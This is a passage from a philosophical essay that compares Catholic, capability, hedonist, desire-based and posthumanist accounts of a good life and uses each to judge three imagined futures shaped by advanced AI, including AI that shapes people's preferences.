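O'Conaill also argues that if humanness itself evolves, the disciples of Jesus could not have been as fully human as people in the future. But that follows only if later people are more human, and they might just be human in a different way. Joe O'Leary, commenting on the article, adds that Christian faith requires only that Jesus was a real human being, not that human nature was complete in his time.

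Delio and Leo could still disagree about particular technologies, such as a brain implant that let people feel one another's pain and made them much more loving. Delio would have some reason to welcome it, while Leo would have to ask whether those people were still living a human life. The commission similarly asks whether such proposals transform human beings or distort them, but people need a criterion to answer this. Delio's talk of greater love does not supply a complete one either, since people could become more loving and lose much of their independence.

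### Whether the view excuses avoidable harm

A harsher charge is that Leo treats avoidable harm as valuable. People who cannot escape suffering understandably look for meaning in it, but that doesn't justify leaving others to suffer. Many people also learn nothing good from suffering. Chronic pain can make a person bitter, and a baby who dies of an infection cannot learn from it. The commission knows of this charge and complains that transhumanists often portray religious belief as resigned and fatalistic.

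Catholic teaching values human limits but also supports medicine that relieves suffering. In 1957 Pope Pius XII told doctors that dying patients could accept pain relief even if it might shorten their lives, and the Vatican dicasteries now welcome AI that helps with diagnosis and offers new treatments. Pope Leo says that people often flourish through their limits, which doesn't imply that everyone gains from suffering.

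The charge is more serious for technologies that do not exist yet. The commission asks how far people may go in overcoming limitations, and answers that they must balance what is technically possible against what is humanly sensible. This is little help to a researcher who wants to prevent the loss of muscle in old age. If she may cure frailty, dementia and heart disease one at a time, she could come close to ending ageing while only relieving suffering. The commission could reply that she is moved by compassion and the transhumanist by resentment, but this difference in motive would not affect how long their patients live. If ageing is only an occasion for good, rather than good in itself, the case against ending it has to rest on side effects such as inequality, on faith, or on separate arguments that mortality itself benefits people.

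### The three test futures

Leo would find much good in the woman's life in the supported future, including her dependence on others at the end. He would object to how her society runs, because she has no part in the shared work of maintaining it. General AIs decide her medical treatment, which the dicasteries forbid. They also regard work as a path to personal growth, and say that technology should not increasingly replace it. Good reasons for each decision would not be enough, because integral development includes taking responsibility as well as receiving benefits. Her last years could still be a time of love and learning, especially if her children help to nurse her rather than leaving it all to machines.

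Catholic teaching condemns much of the ageless future. In 1987 the Vatican's doctrinal office rejected projects to build artificial wombs as contrary to the dignity of the embryo, which would rule out the way every child in this future begins life. The dicasteries would add that an AI cannot give a child real empathy, although these children also have human parents. The commission calls the transhumanist pursuit of immortality naive and arrogant. But the four-hundred-year-old man can still die, and he still needs other people. On a version of the view without the religious premises, he might flourish through these limits if he remembers them and if everyone can have what he has.

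Leo rejects the successor future most firmly, because he holds that nothing may replace humanity. His tradition holds that it is good for human beings to exist, which is the premise the Aristotelians lacked. The commission says that every human existence has infinite value, and it endorses the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that people should act so that authentically human life on earth can continue. *Antiqua et Nova* warns against ever ascribing undue worth to AI, so the successors' theorems and music could not make up for the loss of humanity. If the successors were conscious, a secular reader would have reason to count their lives as valuable too. She might still mourn humanity, but Leo's observations about compassion and need would not be enough for her to conclude that the successors' world was a failure.

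## The view that people must be able to choose among ways of flourishing

Catholics, Aristotelians and atheists who live in the same country have different accounts of the good life, and their government cannot act on all of them at once. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum offer a standard that all three groups might accept. They judge a society by what each of its members is really able to do and be, and they leave people to decide which opportunities to take up. Sen helped shape the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) annual reports, which compare countries in this way. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) extends the approach to AI, arguing that the choices people have and can realise are what matter about the technology.

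### Fasting and starving

Sen calls what a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished, her functionings. Her capabilities are the functionings she could achieve if she chose to. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, explains the difference with Sen's example of a person who is fasting and a person who is starving. The two may be equally undernourished, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

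Income is a poor guide to capability, because people need different amounts of it to be able to do the same things. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, cites Sen's example of a wheelchair user, who needs more resources than other people to get around equally well.

Economists have often valued a set of options by the best one in it. If a woman's three options are worth 10, 7 and 4 to her, the set is worth 10, and it is still worth 10 if the other two disappear. Sen and Nussbaum reject this method because they think the freedom to choose has value in itself. An AI system that found everyone's best option and closed off the rest would do no harm by the economists' measure, but people would lose most of their capabilities. Nussbaum accepts, however, that capabilities would be pointless if nobody ever used them.

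Sen has deliberately not listed the most important capabilities, a choice that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* calls "under-theorization". He wants people to settle the matter by public discussion. Nussbaum thinks he needs a list, because freedoms conflict and some of them are bad. A factory's freedom to pollute, for example, limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is good in itself, like male strength, even though people can misuse it. Nussbaum was not satisfied, since an employer's freedom to discriminate by race is unjust by definition. She seems right that a theory of justice needs a list. Sen needs less, because he mostly wants to compare societies, and people can often tell which of two societies is freer without ranking every freedom.

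### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and argues that a decent government must secure ten central capabilities for everyone:

1. Life: living out a human lifespan of normal length.
2. Bodily health: having good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from violence, with choice over sex and reproduction.
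4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind freely, with the help of a good education.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving, and feeling gratitude and justified anger.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of the good and planning one's own life.
7. Affiliation: living with and caring about other people, and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
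9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking an effective part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Each capability has a threshold, a minimum that the government owes to every citizen, so Nussbaum would reject a future that left a billion people in misery, however good everyone else's lives were. She leaves the exact level to each nation's courts and legislature, and wants them to aim high without being utopian. A surplus of one capability cannot make up for a shortage of another. An ample minimum may be enough for housing, but she insists on political equality, because giving women half as many votes as men would insult them. She does not say how a society should deal with inequality above the thresholds.

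Sometimes a government cannot secure two capabilities at once. Poor parents in India, for example, may need their child's wages so badly that they keep the child out of school. Nussbaum calls such a choice tragic, because either option wrongs someone, and she wants governments to change the circumstances that force it. The state of Kerala did this by offering flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and it nearly eliminated illiteracy. Advanced AI could end many tragic choices by making care, teaching and medicine cheap, so supporters of this view have a strong reason to want it.

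For Nussbaum, a capability also requires both an ability and the opportunity to use it, so neither a skill nor a legal right is enough by itself. A woman who has learned to criticise her government but would go to prison for it has only what Nussbaum calls an internal capability. A woman who may say what she likes but never learned to think critically also lacks the full capability.

### Adaptive preferences

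An adaptive preference is one that a person has lowered to match what they can get. Jon Elster brought the idea into philosophy in the early 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* cites Sen's evidence that deprived people may lower their expectations to cope. Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no electricity, teachers or buses and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. A government that asked only whether they were satisfied would have done nothing to help them.

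Some adaptation is healthy. Nussbaum's example is a child who stops wishing to fly like a bird. She thinks that only an account of what people are entitled to can distinguish this child from the women in Andhra Pradesh, but she never defines adaptive preferences exactly. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, considers a definition that would fit her later work: a person has an adaptive preference if she does not want something on the list and came not to want it without ever having had the opportunity for it.

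AI makes the problem more pressing because it helps form the wants it serves. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological evidence that people build their preferences through what they do and use, rather than simply consulting a fixed set. In one of their examples, a weekend of YouTube recommendations turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that if a system can induce, intensify or narrow the wants it then satisfies, people's choices are no longer independent evidence of what is good for them.

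A preference that forms because someone lacks options raises a different problem from one that an AI induces. Suppose a lonely teenager stops wanting friends because an AI companion is the only company she can get. Her preference is adaptive in the ordinary sense, and the remedy is to give her a real chance of friendship. Now suppose she has plenty of chances to make friends, but using the companion has led her to prefer its company. She may still have every capability on Nussbaum's list. A capability theorist can object only if the teenager has lost some of her practical reason, for instance because she can no longer step back and ask whether she wants to live like this.

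Kanwal and Tran want AI developers to make sure that people would endorse, on reflection, the ways AI changes their values. This is sensible, but a persuasive enough system could produce the endorsement too. People also can't object to all shaping of preferences, since parents and schools do it constantly. It would help to check whether the teenager has spent time without the companion, and whether she could give it up without losing much else. Even so, the capability approach is better for detecting missing options than for detecting manipulation of people who have plenty of options.

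### The liberal objection

The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that people in a free society will always hold reasonable but incompatible views about the meaning and purpose of life. A government that acts on one of these views tells everyone else that they are mistaken about what matters most to them. Rawls thought this would damage their self-respect, by which he meant the conviction that their own idea of the good is worth pursuing. He therefore wanted a society's basic principles to be ones that all reasonable citizens could accept for political purposes, each for their own reasons. A list of ten things that every good government must secure looks like the sort of official ideal he opposed.

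Nussbaum replies that her list is of this acceptable kind. She calls it a "module," Rawls's word for something that people can fit into many different religions and philosophies. People can accept it more easily because it is short and because she wants governments to secure capabilities rather than functionings. Many Amish people in the United States, for example, believe that taking part in politics is wrong. They would object to compulsory voting, but they can support everyone's right to vote. Nussbaum also declines to say that an independent life is better than an obedient one. She would let people live under an authoritarian religion as long as they have basic opportunities and can leave.

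Nussbaum's reply works less well for children, because she defends compulsory schooling as preparation for adult capabilities. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. These parents may reasonably suspect that the education she defends would make their children less likely to stay Amish.

Terlazzo raises a more general difficulty. She argues that respecting people involves both letting them live by their own convictions and recognising them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum's focus on capabilities achieves the first. But Nussbaum also describes the capabilities as part of what makes a life "fully human", and a government that adopted this description would be telling people who saw no value in one of them that they misunderstood their own humanity.

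Nussbaum could answer by dropping the phrase and claiming only that governments owe people these opportunities. Officials in Andhra Pradesh could then run a bus service without telling any woman that she was wrong not to want it. This seems enough for most public policy, but may not be for a personal AI. An assistant that talks to one of these women every day has to either encourage her to want more or leave her wants alone, and giving her opportunities does not settle which it should do.

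### Confucian, Ubuntu and Buddhist views

Nussbaum's claim to wide agreement needs testing against traditions that did not grow out of European liberalism. Confucians place the good life in relationships and the duties that go with them. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his disciples, one disciple calls devotion to parents and elder brothers the root of humaneness. Confucius himself says that children owe their parents reverence, and complains that people think it is enough to feed them, as they feed their dogs and horses. His follower Mencius says that a ruler must secure people's livelihoods before he can expect them to be good.

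A Confucian can therefore support Nussbaum on food, health and education, but may think it isn't enough to secure capabilities. If children could care for their ageing parents and none did, a government would have secured the capability while people lost much of what makes life good. Confucians disagree more about politics. Confucius says that someone who does not hold an office should not plan its policies. Among modern writers, Daniel Bell defends government by officials selected for ability and virtue, while Sungmoon Kim defends a Confucian form of democracy. A reader who agrees with Bell has less reason to object to rule by very able AIs, though Confucius also expected rulers to improve their people by personal example.

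Ubuntu is a southern African ethic often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu calls social harmony the greatest good and says that anger and resentment damage it. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, writing about African thought more broadly, argues that people become persons in a community over time and can fail to do so. Nussbaum, by contrast, says that capabilities belong first to individuals and only derivatively to groups, and her list of capabilities includes justified anger. Believers in Ubuntu could accept nearly all of her list as what a community owes its members. They would have more trouble accepting that people must be free to leave the community, although the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye argues that African communities should respect a person's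 ability to question them.

Buddhists have a different reason for doubt. In the sermon traditionally regarded as his first, the Buddha traces suffering to craving and teaches that people can end it by giving craving up. On this view, having more options does not help people if it only gives them more to crave. But Buddhist texts do not recommend destitution. In one early discourse, a king fails to provide for the poor, and his people turn to theft and then to killing. Buddhists can therefore support the capabilities that protect people from poverty.

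Buddhists may disagree with Nussbaum about contentment. A monk who wants very little looks much like someone with adaptive preferences. On the definition Terlazzo considers, the difference is whether the monk once had the opportunity for more. According to tradition, the Buddha did, because he left a palace, but a boy who entered a monastery at seven may not have. Many Buddhists would reply that freedom from craving is good for the boy regardless of how he gained it.

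So followers of all three traditions can accept most of the list for their own reasons, which is all that Nussbaum needs. They are less likely to agree on political participation, the right to leave, or whether opportunity is enough. Nussbaum would not treat this as a refutation, because she thinks the quality of the arguments matters, not the number of supporters. That is a fair position for a philosopher, but it means her list depends more on those arguments than on existing agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports a criticism by the philosopher Alison Jaggar that Nussbaum pays too little attention to inequalities of power.

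### AI for many conceptions of flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) ask how AI could support flourishing when people disagree about what it is. They think research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm. The group, which includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants systems that actively help people to live well. To avoid paternalism, it proposes that users decide what flourishing means for them and that many institutions share the oversight of AI. For example, a user might ask an assistant to hold her to her long-term plans when she is tempted to abandon them. The group accepts this because she has consented, but objects when a company sets such goals for her.

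In the proposed arrangement, developers would build general models that communities could adapt. A profession or a religious group could write its norms into a module that runs on top of the model, and members who disagreed could copy the module, change it and leave. Companies and charities could sell modules too, such as a homeschooling package for parents. Public involvement has some precedent. The Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, recruited about a thousand people to draft principles for a language model. The model trained on them showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks. But Laukkonen and colleagues also cite evidence that standard alignment training can make a model's answers less varied and less like those of a human population, so developers will have to work to achieve pluralism.

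The plan still chooses among conceptions of the good, as its proponents largely admit. They write that nobody can take a "view from nowhere", and that designers have to make a normative choice when values really conflict. They choose to favour values that leave room for liberty and pluralism. A community that wants to stop its members from leaving could not have the AI it wants. Nussbaum makes the same choice when she requires that people be able to leave an authoritarian religion.

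Developers would still decide how the general model behaves and what no module may change. When OpenAI consulted more than a thousand people about its rules for models, it adopted some of their suggestions and rejected others as too risky. The person who picks a module is also not always the one who lives with it. A child raised with her parents' homeschooling package may come to want only what it has prepared her for, which would bring back the problem of adaptive preferences.

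Laukkonen and colleagues go too far when they say that any centralised attempt to define the good life inevitably becomes paternalistic or authoritarian. A government that guaranteed Nussbaum's ten thresholds would define part of a good life centrally while leaving people free to ignore it. A market in modules may even need such a guarantee, since without one poor families might get only the modules that advertisers pay for. The plan is reasonable and liberal, and its supporters would do better to defend it as liberal than to suggest that it leaves the choice entirely to users.

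### The three test futures

The woman in the supported future has excellent bodily health for most of her life. But Nussbaum also cares how people come to be healthy. If they are well nourished but have no say in it, she writes, they are "being taken care of the way we take care of infants". AIs choose this woman's treatment and explain their reasons when she asks. To reach Nussbaum's threshold, she would also need to be able to refuse the treatment, or to choose a riskier drug that let her go on singing.

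She does better on practical reason in the rest of her life, since she chose to marry, have children and join the choir. How much better depends on whether her education showed her other ways to live. Affiliation is easier to judge, because she has family and friends and is the equal of every other human being.

The woman falls well below the threshold for political control. Nussbaum denies that people have a political right if it exists only on paper. If the woman can vote but the AIs set the budget regardless of the result, she has no effective part in politics. Everyone else is in the same position, but that equality doesn't bring her up to the minimum. Neither does her contentment, since she has never known anything else.

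People already leave interest rates to central bankers, which a defender of this future could cite as a precedent, but a parliament can change a central bank's powers or take them back. The supported future would meet the standard if its citizens could do the same with the AIs' powers, even if they rarely did. They would also have to keep learning how government works, because people who no longer understood a budget could not really take control of one.

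Such control would also make their other capabilities more secure. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who lived on a loan from her brothers and could have lost everything if they had asked for it back. The people of the supported future depend on their AIs in much the same way. On this view, their society is flawed because they cannot take part in governing it. An Aristotelian would still find something missing if they were able to take part but never did so.

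How well the ageless future does by this standard depends largely on whether people can refuse what nearly everyone accepts. Machines gestate every child, but Nussbaum's list includes choice in reproduction, so a woman who wanted to carry her own child should be able to. People should also be able to decline the enhancements without becoming outcasts. A treatment that steadied moods so much that nobody could grieve would take away part of the capability for emotions. With these freedoms, the ageless future could do better than the present on most of the list. Nussbaum ties human dignity to being mortal and vulnerable, but the four-hundred-year-old man is still both.

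The successor future contains nobody to whom Nussbaum's list applies. She extends her approach to animals, but she limits the equal political entitlements in her theory to those who are born to human parents and capable of some active striving. She would have to extend the theory again to cover AIs. She could still judge how humanity ended. If people had fewer children because they freely preferred other lives, she would have little reason to object, because they were using a capability on her list. If the AIs had gradually taught them not to want children, or had left them without the time, money or hope to raise any, their disappearance would be the result of an injustice, even if it was peaceful.

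## The view that people's own experience and judgement decide

By Nussbaum's standard, a woman with no say in politics lacks something even if she has never wanted one and would not enjoy it. Many philosophers doubt that a list of goods can settle what her life lacks. They think how well a life goes depends on what the person enjoys, what she wants, or how she judges her life as a whole. These views do not require a theory of human nature, so their supporters can assess the life of a four-hundred-year-old man without first deciding whether he still has a human life form, a question the Aristotelians could not settle.

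### Pleasure as the only good

Hedonists have to explain why achievement and friendship are good for a person only because of the pleasure they bring. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) argues that if fame could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could also benefit her after her death. Van Gogh badly wanted people to appreciate his work, and after he died they did, but his life was still unfortunate. Bramble concludes that nothing benefits or harms a person unless it changes what her experiences are like.

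Bramble also rejects the compromise that pleasure benefits a person only when it comes with the real thing, such as real fame. He rejects it because it implies that losing her fame without noticing would harm her, even though her experiences stayed the same. That leaves only experience, and he assumes that pleasure and pain are what matter in it.

The van Gogh example is less decisive than Bramble needs. Fame after death might have made van Gogh's life slightly better without making it good. Bramble reasonably replies that he sees no reason why such benefits should always be slight. But many people would think it worse for van Gogh if all his paintings had burned the day after his funeral.

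Hedonists have a simple explanation of why pain is bad for a baby, a dog or a king. The same explanation would apply to any AI that could feel pain.

### Getting what one wants

A father who wants his daughter to be safe wants more than the belief that she is safe, and desire theorists can account for this. Desire theorists who count only informed desires can also explain why a thirsty man gains nothing by drinking from a well he doesn't know is poisoned.

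Desire theorists' best argument is that what is good for a person should not be alien to her. If a woman fully understands what it is like to play serious chess and still doesn't want to, it is hard to see how years of chess would improve her life. They can also explain why people need such different things without calling anyone defective.

But desires change. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood considers someone who will want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin (a children's game) instead would not make him better off, even if he used to want it. Some theorists hope that fully informed desires would be stable, but Heathwood sees nothing incoherent in a fully informed person changing what he wants for its own sake.

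### Sumner's authentic happiness

The philosopher L. W. Sumner argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that well-being is authentic happiness. A person is happy if she finds the conditions of her life satisfying or fulfilling. Her happiness is authentic if it is both informed and autonomous. It is informed if it does not depend on ignorance she would mind, and autonomous if she judges her life by her own standards.

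Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, describes a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all pretending for their own gain. Hedonists have to say that his life is as good as it would be if the love were real. Desire theorists can call it worse, because he wants people to love him. Sumner would ask whether the businessman would still endorse his life if he knew the truth. If the businessman would not mind, Sumner accepts that, because he thinks people should decide for themselves how much their ignorance matters. Bognar (2010) objects in *Authentic Happiness* that this makes Sumner's theory an extreme form of subjectivism.

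Sumner also argues that human excellence cannot be the standard of well-being, because being good is not the same as flourishing, a gap that Foot's account also leaves open. Neera Badhwar replies that an objective standard is still possible.

Sumner deals better with disappointment than desire theorists do. A lawyer may long to be a judge and then find the work dreary. Sumner thinks even informed desires leave a gap between what people expect and what they experience, so he asks how satisfied the lawyer is once she has the job. Sobel (1998), in *Sumner on welfare*, replies that a preference isn't informed until the person truly appreciates what she is choosing. This is a reasonable demand for careers, which other people can describe to her, but nobody can meet it for a kind of life that no one has yet led.

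### Nozick's experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known objection to hedonism in 1974 and revised it in 1989. In the later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, a machine can give a person any experience she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. Everything feels real to her, and she doesn't remember entering the machine. Other people can use machines too, so nobody needs her outside. She has to choose whether to spend the rest of her life in the machine.

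If only experience matters, someone with an ordinary life should, for her own sake, enter Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate a better one. Most people say they would not. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 77% of 1,642 philosophers would refuse and 13% would accept. Nozick concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel, particularly about really doing things and living in contact with reality.

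This is an inference to the best explanation, since a majority can be wrong about what is good for them. Baber (2008) goes further in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, arguing that the thought experiment presupposes a desire theory and so can't be evidence for or against any account of well-being. That seems too strong, because people's choices can be evidence of what is good for them even if choosing something doesn't make it good.

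According to Fletcher in *Desire-fulfilment theory*, desire theorists avoid Nozick's objection because a person in the machine only seems to get what she wants. But some people want to enter, and if they are well informed, a desire theorist has to say they would be better off inside.

### Telling people they are already in the machine

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, suspected that people refuse to enter an experience machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. In a 2010 study, he told students to imagine they had been in one all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three versions of the question.

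Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, followed this up in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He made some students Nozick's original offer and asked others to advise a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tested whether people refuse the machine because they would lose their family and friends.

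| Study | Participants | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | 79 students | Enter or not (Nozick's offer) | 16% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay or leave; real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay or leave; real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay or leave; real life is as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
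| Weijers | 82 students | Advise Boris; machine far more enjoyable | 55% |
| Rowland | 81 people online | Advise Boris; both lives equally enjoyable | 10% |
| Weijers | 140 people online | Enter or not; machine far more enjoyable | 42% |
| Weijers | 101 people online | The same, but family and friends have entered machines of their own | 68% |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. His best evidence is the Monaco group, half of whom would rather keep a virtual life than be rich in reality. The prison group is much weaker evidence, because almost anyone would want to avoid prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only this group's figure, as if it were the result of the whole study. The groups were also so small that one student's answer changed a group's result by about four percentage points.

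Weijers's intermediate versions allow a rough estimate of how much the bias explains. Support for the machine was 40 points higher for Boris than for Nozick's offer. By Weijers's count, 16 of those points came from removing distractions from the story, 12 from choosing for a stranger and 12 from dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. Even if status quo bias accounts for all of the last two effects, it explains 24 of the 40 points.

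It also doesn't explain why 45% still told Boris to choose reality, although he would enjoy the machine far more. When Rowland made the pleasure equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Critics consider it a serious flaw that people could not answer that the two lives were equally good, but Rowland also asked for their reasons, and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference. I worry more that Boris gave up no pleasure by choosing reality, so someone almost certain that only pleasure matters might still have chosen it to be safe. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

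Much of that weight may come from people's ties to others. Support for the machine rose from 42% to 68% when the scenario had family and friends already in machines of their own. This helps hedonists less than it seems to, because the machine would provide equally pleasant company, so someone who stays out for her real friends cares about more than her experiences. She might be thinking of her duties rather than her own good, although Weijers told people to ignore the effects on others. Overall, the experience machine no longer seems a decisive argument against hedonism, but it is still fairly good evidence against it.

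### Manufactured approval

Forrester, in *The Desire Machine*, imagines a minor operation that makes a person want everything that actually happens. Unlike the experience machine, it changes her desires rather than her perceptions. She goes back to the same job and marriage and approves of both. She also approves of every injustice in the world and stops trying to change anything. Since she gets everything she wants and enjoys it, hedonists and desire theorists both seem committed to recommending the operation.

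Governments already face a mild form of this problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that when officials nudge people, steering their choices without forcing them, the nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves. But Sunstein (2017) recognises in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this test is ambiguous when the nudge produces the later preference. For example, a university might steer a student towards law and make her glad she studied it, even though she would have been just as glad to have studied medicine.

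Advanced technology could make approval very easy to produce. A drug could do it, or an AI tutor that shaped a child's tastes from the start. The results from De Brigard's Monaco group suggest that status quo bias would produce some approval even without such methods. So if nearly everyone in some future society likes it and would refuse to go back, that is only weak evidence that the society is good for them.

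### Choosing to become someone else

The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that asking people to judge a change before they go through it often fails, because some experiences teach a person something she could not have known beforehand and also change what she values. Paul calls these transformative experiences. In her best-known example, you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they also say that you can't understand it while you are human. They are sincere, but they now judge as vampires. Having a first child is a more ordinary case. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that people's own judgement gives no unique answer to such choices, because people might be happy whichever option they choose.

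One reply is to judge a change by people's current informed desires. This standard rules out the desire machine for anyone who cares about justice, but it also rules out too many other changes. Forrester points out that by a child's standards, an adult who no longer wants to be an astronaut has made a mistake. Allowing only changes that make a person's existing desires more coherent doesn't help much, since few adults' desires are a coherent extension of what they wanted at five. And if Paul is right, people today cannot be fully informed about radically different lives.

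Judging by people's later desires respects those who live the new lives. But it favours desires that are easy to satisfy, and the easiest are desires for whatever already happens, which brings back the problem of the desire machine.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, proposes combining the values a person has at different times. Suppose a woman is considering a treatment that would change her values. She now rates life without it at 8 and life with it at 2. If she refused, she would later rate her life at 6, and if she accepted, at 10. If her present and later ratings count equally, refusing averages 7 and accepting averages 6, so she should refuse. But if the treatment's makers strengthen it until she would later rate her treated life at 14, accepting averages 8, so she should accept. A simple average therefore gives some protection against approval that the treatment itself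 produces, but a strong enough treatment can overcome it.

The remaining option is to require that people freely choose the change itself, which fits Sumner's condition that happiness be autonomous. I think this is the most useful reply because it draws attention to how people came to approve of the change. It works best if people can change in stages, reverse the change, and talk to others who declined it. It helps much less with children, who acquire their first values without choosing them, or with adults dealing with a very persuasive AI.

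Free choice also doesn't explain what would be wrong with the desire machine if a well-informed woman chose it. Forrester thinks satisfied desires benefit her more when their objects are worth wanting. This gives the right answer, but her own attitudes then no longer settle what is good for her. Forrester accepts that what is worth wanting can depend on the creature, since dog food is a fitting thing for a dog to want. That brings back something close to the question these theories were meant to avoid, which is what kind of being she is.

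### The three test futures

A hedonist would approve of the supported future if the woman enjoys her garden, her choir and her grandchildren. Its main fault would be her painful last years, and her lack of political power would matter only if it made her or others unhappy. A desire theorist would ask whether, knowing the alternatives, she would want to be needed or to have a say. Sumner would ask whether she is satisfied by her own standards. It helps that she hears good reasons for the AIs' decisions, but if the AIs also taught her what to expect from life, her satisfaction may be an adaptive preference rather than an autonomous judgement.

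The ageless future looks excellent to a hedonist. If each year is equally pleasant, a life of 400 years contains about four and a half times as much pleasure as one of 88. The steadier moods are an improvement if they remove more misery than joy. Desire theorists can also approve, since most people want to keep their health and many want to go on living.

Sumner would have more doubts. Young adults there choose enhancement when everyone they know already has it, like the person whose friends are all vampires, and the enhancement then alters the moods in which they judge it. He could be more confident if many people declined or gave up the enhancements and their lives went worse by their own standards. He could learn very little from the four-hundred-year-old man's contentment if nobody could decline.

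For a hedonist, the value of the successor future depends entirely on whether the AIs have feelings. If they have none, their theorems and music benefit nobody. If they feel great and lasting pleasure, this could be the best of the three futures, and the absence of humans would not count against it. A desire theorist first has to decide whether an AI without experiences can want anything. Sumner would look at how each new AI came to be satisfied with its existence, because its makers could have built that satisfaction in.

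The last human beings may have wanted humanity to continue. Some desire theorists would say that humanity's disappearance made those people's lives go worse. Bramble would deny this, because the disappearance happened after they had died and so could not affect their experience.

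## The view that the standard should reach beyond human beings

Hedonists give human beings no special place, because they count pleasure equally whoever feels it. Some philosophers and technologists go further and argue that the best lives may be beyond what any present human being could live. If so, people who judge the future only by human flourishing may be aiming far too low. The milder version of this view holds that people would do well to become more than human, while the stronger version holds that AI systems could replace human beings and nothing important would be lost.

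### Bostrom on posthuman capacities

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defends the milder version. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one basic capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The capacities he discusses are healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman. He sets aside feasibility, cost and the effects on society, so he does not conclude that people should try to become posthuman.

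Bostrom begins his discussion of lifespan with how much people already do to stay alive and healthy. Many say they would like to live to about 85 or 90, but he distrusts such answers. In one poll, only 27% wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. He suspects that when people are asked how long they want to live, they answer in a way that shows they have come to terms with death. A simpler explanation is that people were told to answer the first poll question based on what they expected old age to be like, while the second may have led them to picture a healthier old age.

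Bostrom has better evidence from old people. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. He thinks very old people are the best judges of whether another year is worth having. If they want one in poor health, they have even more reason to want one in good health. This is good evidence about life at ninety, but no one has lived long enough to provide similar evidence about life at four hundred.

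On cognition, Bostrom observes that gifted musicians usually work harder at music than people with no talent for it. An extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but extra ability does not seem to lose its value in this way. He predicts that even people locked up alone for life, with books and instruments but no audience, would keep developing their strongest talents. He thinks it would be strange if improvement stopped being worthwhile exactly where present human ability ends. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that some people may be gifted because they cared so much about the skill to begin with. The argument makes it plausible that somewhat greater abilities would be good, but it gives less support to the claim that vastly greater ones would be.

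Emotion is the hardest of the three to define, because a better emotional life involves more than pleasure. Bostrom wants people to respond more fittingly to events and to one another, and he thinks there may be valuable feelings that human brains cannot produce. Adults may be unable to understand these posthuman emotions, just as a young child cannot understand why adults care so much about romantic love. But people would have to decide which emotions to strengthen, and they already disagree about some, such as justified anger, which Nussbaum would keep and many Buddhists would not.

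Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and reasonably supposes that such a large area contains valuable things. The range of possible posthuman lives is likewise far larger than that of human ones, but Bostrom accepts that it also contains more ways to be miserable. The comparison therefore supports careful exploration rather than confidence.

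### Whether the change would be good for the person who changes

Bostrom thinks a person could become posthuman and still be the same person, keeping her memories and many of her desires while she gained new abilities. Joe Bloggs may agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own, but if Bloggs had to lose his memories, goals and personality to become like Haydn, he would no longer be there to benefit. Bostrom is most confident that a person would remain the same person if she changed gradually, chose each step freely, could still use her old abilities and kept many of her friends.

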